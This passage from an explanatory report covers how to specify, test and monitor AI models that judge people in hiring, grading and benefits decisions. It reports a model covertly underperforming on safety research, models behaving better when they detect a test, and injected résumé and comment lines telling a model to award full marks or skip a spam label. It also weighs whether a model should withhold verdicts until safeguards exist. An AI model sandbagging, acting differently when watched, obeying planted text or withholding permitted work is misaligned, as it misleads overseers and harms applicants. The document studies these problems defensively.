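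### An output format with room for doubt

A rule that allows the model to abstain has little effect if the software cannot record an abstention. The next table gives a format with the necessary fields, filled in for the nursery applicant.

| Field | What it can contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | "Met", "not met" or "insufficient evidence" for each criterion | Childcare diploma: met. Background check: insufficient evidence. |
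| Evidence | A quotation and page number for each "met" or "not met" | "Diploma in Childcare, June 2024", page 1 |
| Gaps | What is missing and whether it could change the verdict | No background-check certificate; she can't start without one |
| Reservations | Any instruction that the model declined or doubts | None |
| Verdict | "Advance", "do not advance" or "no verdict" | No verdict |
| Referral | The question for the reviewer, or "none" | Does she have a certificate, and what is its date? |

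The evidence should come before the verdict because a model writes from beginning to end and may otherwise choose evidence to fit the verdict it has already written. A model that reasons before it answers may have settled on a verdict already, but the order still helps the reviewer. The deployer's program should accept "do not advance" only if at least one criterion is marked "not met" and the quotation for it appears in the file, much as in Alsayed's interview rules. It should send any reply it can't parse to a person.

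Deployers that can't use so many fields should at least add a third option to "yes" and "no". OpenAI gives an example of a coding assistant that can reply only by calling functions, one of which is for asking a clarifying question. A hiring program could have a similar function for referrals. For numerical scores, the extra option should be an empty field with a reason beside it. A special value such as −1 is risky because a program that sorts applicants by score will put anyone with that value last.

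If the format allows only "yes" or "no" and the evidence supports neither, the model should break the format and reply "insufficient evidence". The resulting error may prompt someone to check, but this may not protect the applicant. Some programs treat every reply except "yes" as a rejection. Others block any token that doesn't fit the format, so the model can't write "insufficient evidence" even if its specification tells it to. Only the deployer can fix these problems.

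### Training the text into a model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A developer still has to train its model to follow such a framework. A typical method starts with a large set of prompts like the examples above. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and people, or another model given the specification, score how well each reply follows it. The developer can then train the model to imitate the best replies, and can also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

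This makes the model more likely to behave as the specification requires but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Spec that its released models didn't yet fully reflect it. Poor scoring or unbalanced examples can also teach the model the wrong behavior. If graders reward any reply that recommends human review, the model will learn to add that recommendation everywhere. If every short file in the training set calls for a referral, it may learn to refer short files even when they are complete. The set therefore needs some short files that are complete and some long ones that lack an essential fact.

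Most deployers can't train the model, but they can put a specification in its instructions. Under the Model Spec, a deployer's instructions outrank a user's, so a recruiter who types "just pick one" shouldn't be able to override the rule on ties. Marking each résumé as quoted text also helps, because quoted text has no authority by default under the Spec. In OpenAI's example, a comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is not spam, and the model should still classify it as spam. Likewise, the model should ignore a line in a résumé instructing it to award full marks.

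### Stating reservations openly

A model may do part of a task badly because training has made it reluctant to do the task. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. That research did not involve judging people, but similar behaviour in a hiring system would be hard to detect and unfair to applicants.

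A specification for consequential judgements should include a rule from Anthropic's constitution, which says that Claude may decline all or part of a task but shouldn't deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise. If a model is reluctant to rank employees for dismissal and returns a careless ranking that looks like its best work, the manager will rely on it, and somebody may lose their job because the model was careless. If the model refuses openly, the manager can look for a better method. The model can use the reservations field to state what it has declined to do.

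Openness also limits what the model may do about a request it objects to. It can tell the landlord that it won't rank families last, but it shouldn't contact the tenants or secretly move families up the list to compensate. OpenAI's Spec has a related root-level rule that forbids models from acting as enforcers of law or morality on their own initiative.

### Whether the model should insist on safeguards

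People who agree on all of this can still disagree about safeguards outside the reply, such as human review, notice and appeal. A strict specification would have the model withhold its judgement until the requester confirms that these exist, while a permissive one would have it answer and leave the safeguards to the deployer.

A strong argument for the strict approach is that nobody else in the conversation represents the person being judged. Many requesters also have no compliance department. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot without his employer's knowledge may never have read the usage policy, so the model's reply may be the only place he reads that somebody should check a rejection.

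One of OpenAI's reasons for trusting deployers is also weaker here than elsewhere. OpenAI gives them wide latitude partly because it expects those that impose overly restrictive rules on their users to do worse in an open market. But a job applicant can't switch to another screening tool if an employer's tool treats her badly, because she isn't its customer, and she may not know that it exists.

On the other hand, the deployer knows things the model doesn't. It may have tested its pass mark, agreed the process with a union and hired reviewers, none of which appears in the prompt. Newsroom America describes a similar division of control in OpenAI's current Spec, where OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Unlike the model, the deployer can also face legal claims over the decision, as the software vendor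 can in the Workday case. An insistent model could even weaken the deployer's responsibility if the deployer came to treat the model's willingness to answer as approval of its process.

Insisting on a human reviewer may not achieve much, because a careless requester can type "yes, someone will review this" as easily as an honest one. The requirement would mainly obstruct people who admit they have no reviewer. A model that applied it inconsistently would also create a new unfairness, since it might score 390 of an employer's 400 applicants and withhold judgement on the other ten for reasons unrelated to them.

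A specification should divide responsibilities according to what the model and the deployer each control. The model controls its own reply, so it should always quote evidence, report gaps, decline unlawful criteria and withhold a verdict when the material can't support one. Deployers don't need to be able to remove these requirements, because removing them would only make the judgement less honest or the treatment of applicants unlawful. The deployer controls everything that happens after the reply, including who reviews it, what the applicant is told and how they can appeal. In a chat where someone will read its comment, the model can mention a missing safeguard once and then do the work.

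There should be an exception when the model has been told that a required safeguard is missing. If a deployer's instructions state that the program will reject applicants automatically and that nobody will look at the results, the model should still report its findings, but refer every case in which it would have recommended rejection and state why. A deployer can evade this rule by deleting that statement from its instructions. The model's provider is better placed to catch this, because it can see 10,000 rejections from one account, while the model has only one résumé. The provider can also ask the deployer for evidence that someone reviews the rejections.

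## Testing whether a model behaves as specified

A deployer can fairly ask a provider for evidence that the model follows its specification, just as the provider can ask the deployer for evidence that someone reviews the model's rejections. To get it, a tester gives the model cases with a known right response and counts the failures. The nursery applicant provides two such cases. The model should advance her if her file is complete and includes the background-check certificate, and it should give no verdict if the certificate is missing.

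### Turning each rule into a test

The table gives a test for each of the main behaviours. Names and other irrelevant traits need the paired tests described earlier.

| Required behaviour | Test | Pass condition | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice missing evidence | Delete one decisive fact from a complete file | The model names the gap and gives no verdict | The model reports gaps in complete files too |
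| Judge consistently | Reword the instruction, reorder the files or rename the answer options | The verdict stays the same | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Report ties | Describe the same qualifications in two different ways | The model reports a tie | The model also calls unequal applicants equal |
| Resist a forced choice | Allow only "yes" or "no" on a file that supports neither | The model replies "insufficient evidence" | The deployer's program stores that reply as a rejection |
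| Withstand pressure | After the model abstains, demand a verdict without adding evidence | The model still abstains | The model ignores new evidence as well |
| Help with ordinary requests | Send complete files with clear answers, and requests for feedback on practice work | The model answers without needless warnings | The model does badly on borderline cases |

A model that always abstained would pass the tests for missing facts, forced choices and pressure, and fail only the easy cases. A tester should write each case in two versions, one that calls for a verdict and one that doesn't, and count a pass only if the model gets both right. For example, a model that handles 90% of incomplete files and 80% of complete ones correctly may get both right in as few as 70% of pairs.

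One prompt is rarely enough to test a rule. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested each rule with a direct request, a request inside a longer scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. For a rule about driving licences, the borderline case could be a licence that expires on the day the job starts, and the pressure could come from a recruiter who needs a "yes" by five o'clock. On a 100-point compliance scale, GPT-4o scored 21 points lower under pressure than on direct requests, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed.

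The wording of the answer options needs testing too. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, changing the names of the yes/no options flipped 19.5% of one open model's answers and 76.9% of another's.

### Scoring the replies

A program can score part of these tests by checking whether the verdict field contains "no verdict" and whether each quotation appears in the file. It can't easily tell whether the model identified the right gap, so testers usually have a second model, called a grader, score the rest.

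*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether models follow its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply, given the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the notes, the researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them compliant or not, and compared the grader's verdicts with the labels. When the two differed, they looked for a mistake in the note, the grader's reading of it or the human label.

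Graders can apply a rule too literally. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models followed a rule in OpenAI's specification that told them to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. The graders failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could have saved a life. Similarly, a grader told that every finding needs a quotation might fail a model for reporting that a résumé doesn't mention a licence, because there is nothing to quote.

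Results also depend on which model does the grading. When Rhodes and Singer had three models from different companies grade GPT-4o's replies, the graders marked it as breaking the firmest rules in 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5% of cases. The graders ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so a tester can trust a comparison between models more than any single percentage. The study's human reviewers checked whether 60 extracted rules applied to an AI system and matched the original text, so this check doesn't show which grader was right about the replies.

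A deployer can check its own grader with a few hundred human judgements. Suppose the grader fails 100 of 1,000 replies. People who haven't seen its verdicts read all 100 failures and a random 100 of the 900 passes. They agree with 80 of the failures and find 5 violations among the passes. That suggests about 45 violations in all 900 passes, so the estimated violation rate is (80 + 45) / 1,000, or 12.5%, rather than the grader's 10%. Because the sample of passes is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9.5% to 18%. Two people should label some of the same replies, because if they interpret a rule differently, it needs rewriting before anyone tests a model on it.

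The tester also has to decide how to count refusals. Rhodes and Singer left them out, which can inflate the score of a model that refuses difficult requests. Counting every refusal as a violation would have lowered the Claude models' scores on OpenAI's specification by 2 to 3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.3. For judgements of people, it is better to report needless refusals separately from wrong verdicts, because the two harm different people.

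### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model passes all 300 test cases in which a fact is missing. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still do this about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the test rules out failure rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. More generally, if a model passes all n cases, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. An employer that screens 50,000 applications a year could need that many, since a 1% failure rate would affect 500 people.

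The 300 cases have to be different from one another. If a tester runs 30 files ten times each, the model may read each file the same way every time, and the extra runs then add almost nothing. In the worst case the tester has evidence from only 30 cases, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/30, or 10%. A common correction estimates how many independent cases the replies are worth:

effective cases = replies / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

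Here m is the number of runs per file and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same file, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per file and a correlation of 0.5, 300 replies give about as much information as 55 independent cases. The same problem arises when a tester makes 300 résumés from one template. Repeated runs are still the right way to measure how much a verdict varies by chance.

Small differences between groups need much larger tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% threshold, the number of pairs is roughly:

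pairs = 7.84 × s / d²

Here s is the share of pairs in which the model decides differently on the two candidates, and d is the gap between the groups. If s is 5%, detecting a one-percentage-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 3,900 pairs. If s is 15%, it takes nearly 12,000. Testing unrelated applicants, half of whom pass, would take far more, about 39,000 in each group.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. Yashwant and colleagues made 90 comparisons in their demonstration audit. At a 5% threshold, four or five would look significant even if the software treated everyone alike. So they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

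### How well models follow published specifications

Researchers have measured how well models follow their developers' specifications, but the results depend heavily on the test. In addition to the studies by Guo and Wolfe and by Rhodes and Singer, *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports an audit in which another AI system pressed models over several turns to break the rules. The table shows how often GPT-4o and a newer OpenAI model failed to follow OpenAI's Model Spec.

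| Test | GPT-4o | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple everyday prompts (Guo and Wolfe) | 28% | 13% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Adversarial conversations (*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*) | 11.7% | 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Firmest rules, two prompts each (Rhodes and Singer) | 41.5% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |

The newer model did better in all three tests, which is fairly good evidence of improvement. But GPT-4o's failure rate ranges from 12% to 42%, so no single figure measures its compliance. GPT-4o even did better in the adversarial conversations than on the simple prompts, presumably because the studies differ in what they count as a violation. The model is also older than the versions of the specification used to test it.

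The same data can give very different violation rates depending on how a study counts violations. Using all four prompts for each rule, Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o broke the firmest rules on 36.2% of prompts but broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. Their method also tends to drop a rule's qualifications, which makes violations look more common than they are.

Anthropic's models have improved too. In adversarial conversations based on Anthropic's own constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. In Rhodes and Singer's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of Anthropic's firmest rules on 88 prompts, but at four prompts per rule, those covered only about 22 rules.

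Ahmed and colleagues had each developer's models grade themselves against the developer's own rules. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. All of these models are old, and the Google figure is especially hard to interpret because its rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research project. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

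No study here reports a separate result for consequential judgements of people. OpenAI's public test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of its specification, an average of fewer than three each, so it could reveal little about hiring or grading even if some of the prompts concern them. The hiring and grading studies discussed earlier measure accuracy, consistency and bias, but not whether a model follows a written specification. Deployers who want to know how well a model follows a specification when judging people will have to write most of the tests themselves.

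Chan wants developers to publish results for every behaviour in their specifications, both before and after release. He accepts that the pressure to report high scores could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. For example, "treat applicants fairly" is easier to pass than "report a tie when two applicants have the same qualifications", but a pass shows much less about how the model behaves.

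### When the specification contradicts itself

Sometimes no reply can satisfy a specification because two of its rules conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values, and compared the replies of 12 models. They then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When the models reply differently and all fail, the rules may be at fault.

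The three graders in that study also often disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and the researchers traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the rules. Frequent disagreement between graders therefore suggests that a rule needs a clearer definition or another example.

Models can also disagree because their developers trained them differently, so Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the specification's text directly in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and had Claude Opus 5 look for contradictions. For each contradiction, Claude had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing nearby in the document resolved the conflict. It reported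 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, it reported 221, of which three were real.

One of the five affects automated screening directly. The model should carry out a transformation without comment when a program will read the output, but it should also point out false premises in a request. If a developer's program asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", the model has to break one of these rules. A program that asks for a one-line summary of "Carla has slowed down" creates much the same conflict if her case records show that she hasn't.

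OpenAI has since revised the document, so it may have fixed some of these contradictions. A deployer can use the same method on its own specification before testing a model against it.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers some hiring software. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has been audited for bias and they have given the required notices. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that an independent auditor must repeat the audit every year and that the employer must publish the results.

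These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool selects 60 men (30%) and 42 women (21%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 21 / 30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that the selection method may be discriminatory. The tool would have had to select at least 48 women to reach 0.80.

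The rule is a rough screen. With half as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If the tool selected 50% of the men and 41% of the women, the gap would still be nine points, but the ratio would be 0.82.

An overall ratio can also hide discrimination in individual jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. The next table shows one way this can happen, with 100 men and 100 women applying for each job.

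| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Reception | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |

*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, and only by race and gender, so a tool that marked down every applicant with a disability could pass. Equal selection rates also don't show that a tool is valid, since an employer that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 without learning who could do the job.

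In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Companies may therefore have carried out fewer audits than the law requires.

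The city has promised to improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes DCWP as more aggressive under its new commissioner, with more money and staff. That description covers the agency's enforcement in general, so it isn't evidence that more employers now comply with Local Law 144.

### What testing before release can miss

A good result on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones. Screeners did worse on real résumés than on artificial ones, and OpenAI's everyday prompts don't include people trying to trick the model. A deployer can make its tests more realistic by using old files, with names removed, in the same format as new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that some situations appear only when very many people use a model, so even a large set of old files won't include all of them.

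Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* can't rule this out as a reason for the improvements it found. Chan expects the problem to grow as models become more aware of their situation. A deployer can reduce the risk by mixing test files into its normal workload, as long as nobody acts on the results and the files stay out of real records.

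An update can make old test results obsolete. Ahmed and colleagues note that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. Chan recounts that in July 2025 an unauthorised change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Deployers should use a dated version of a model where the provider offers one, and repeat their tests before switching to another version.

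The developer's tests also don't include the deployer's prompt, forms and software. So a deployer should test the whole system, including what the software does when the model replies "insufficient evidence". Chan suggests that deployers might publish their own specifications, which could be more useful than the developer's because they can cover a particular field in detail.

A deployer that keeps editing its prompt until the model passes every test will overestimate how well the system works. Chatrath and colleagues avoid a similar problem by choosing a review policy on one set of cases, then testing it unchanged on new cases. An employer with 600 old applications could use 300 to improve its prompt and keep the other 300 for a final test. If the system fails and the employer edits the prompt again, the employer needs new applications for the next test.

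### Monitoring a model in use

Once a model is judging real people, its deployer can detect changes by rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week. GPT-6.1 Sol's "fit" or "not fit" labels differed from a résumé's usual label about 1.7% of the time, so an employer that reruns 200 résumés each week should expect three or four unusual labels. Ten or more would be very unlikely by chance, and the employer should find out what changed before relying on new verdicts. It should also track how often the model abstains. If abstentions fall from 12% to 3% while the applications look much the same, the model may have started guessing.

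If caseworkers used to override 6% of the model's verdicts and now override 2%, the model may have improved or they may have stopped checking. If they still catch as many planted errors as before, the model has probably improved. Counting overrides by criterion is more useful than counting only the total, since 30 corrections to "income" in one month probably have a common cause.

Appeals can reveal mistakes that reviewers can't see in the file. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy, because people who don't know that a model judged them have little reason to appeal. An office that improves its notices may get more appeals even if the model makes no more mistakes.

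Outcomes are the best evidence of validity, although they arrive late. After a year, an employer can compare new employees' performance with the model's findings, and a university can do the same with students' results. Neither can see how the people it turned away would have done, but a university could set aside a few places for applicants chosen at random from those who meet its minimum requirements but whom the model would have rejected.

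The deployer should decide in advance which results will make it stop using the model, because once it depends on the system it will be tempted to explain away bad results. A benefits office might stop automatic approvals if a monthly check of 100 cases finds more than three mistakes, and send every case to caseworkers until it has found the cause. It should record what happened, how serious it was and what the office changed, which is close to what Chan asks developers to publish. The office also has to reopen earlier cases that the same fault may have affected, because fixing the model doesn't correct its past decisions.
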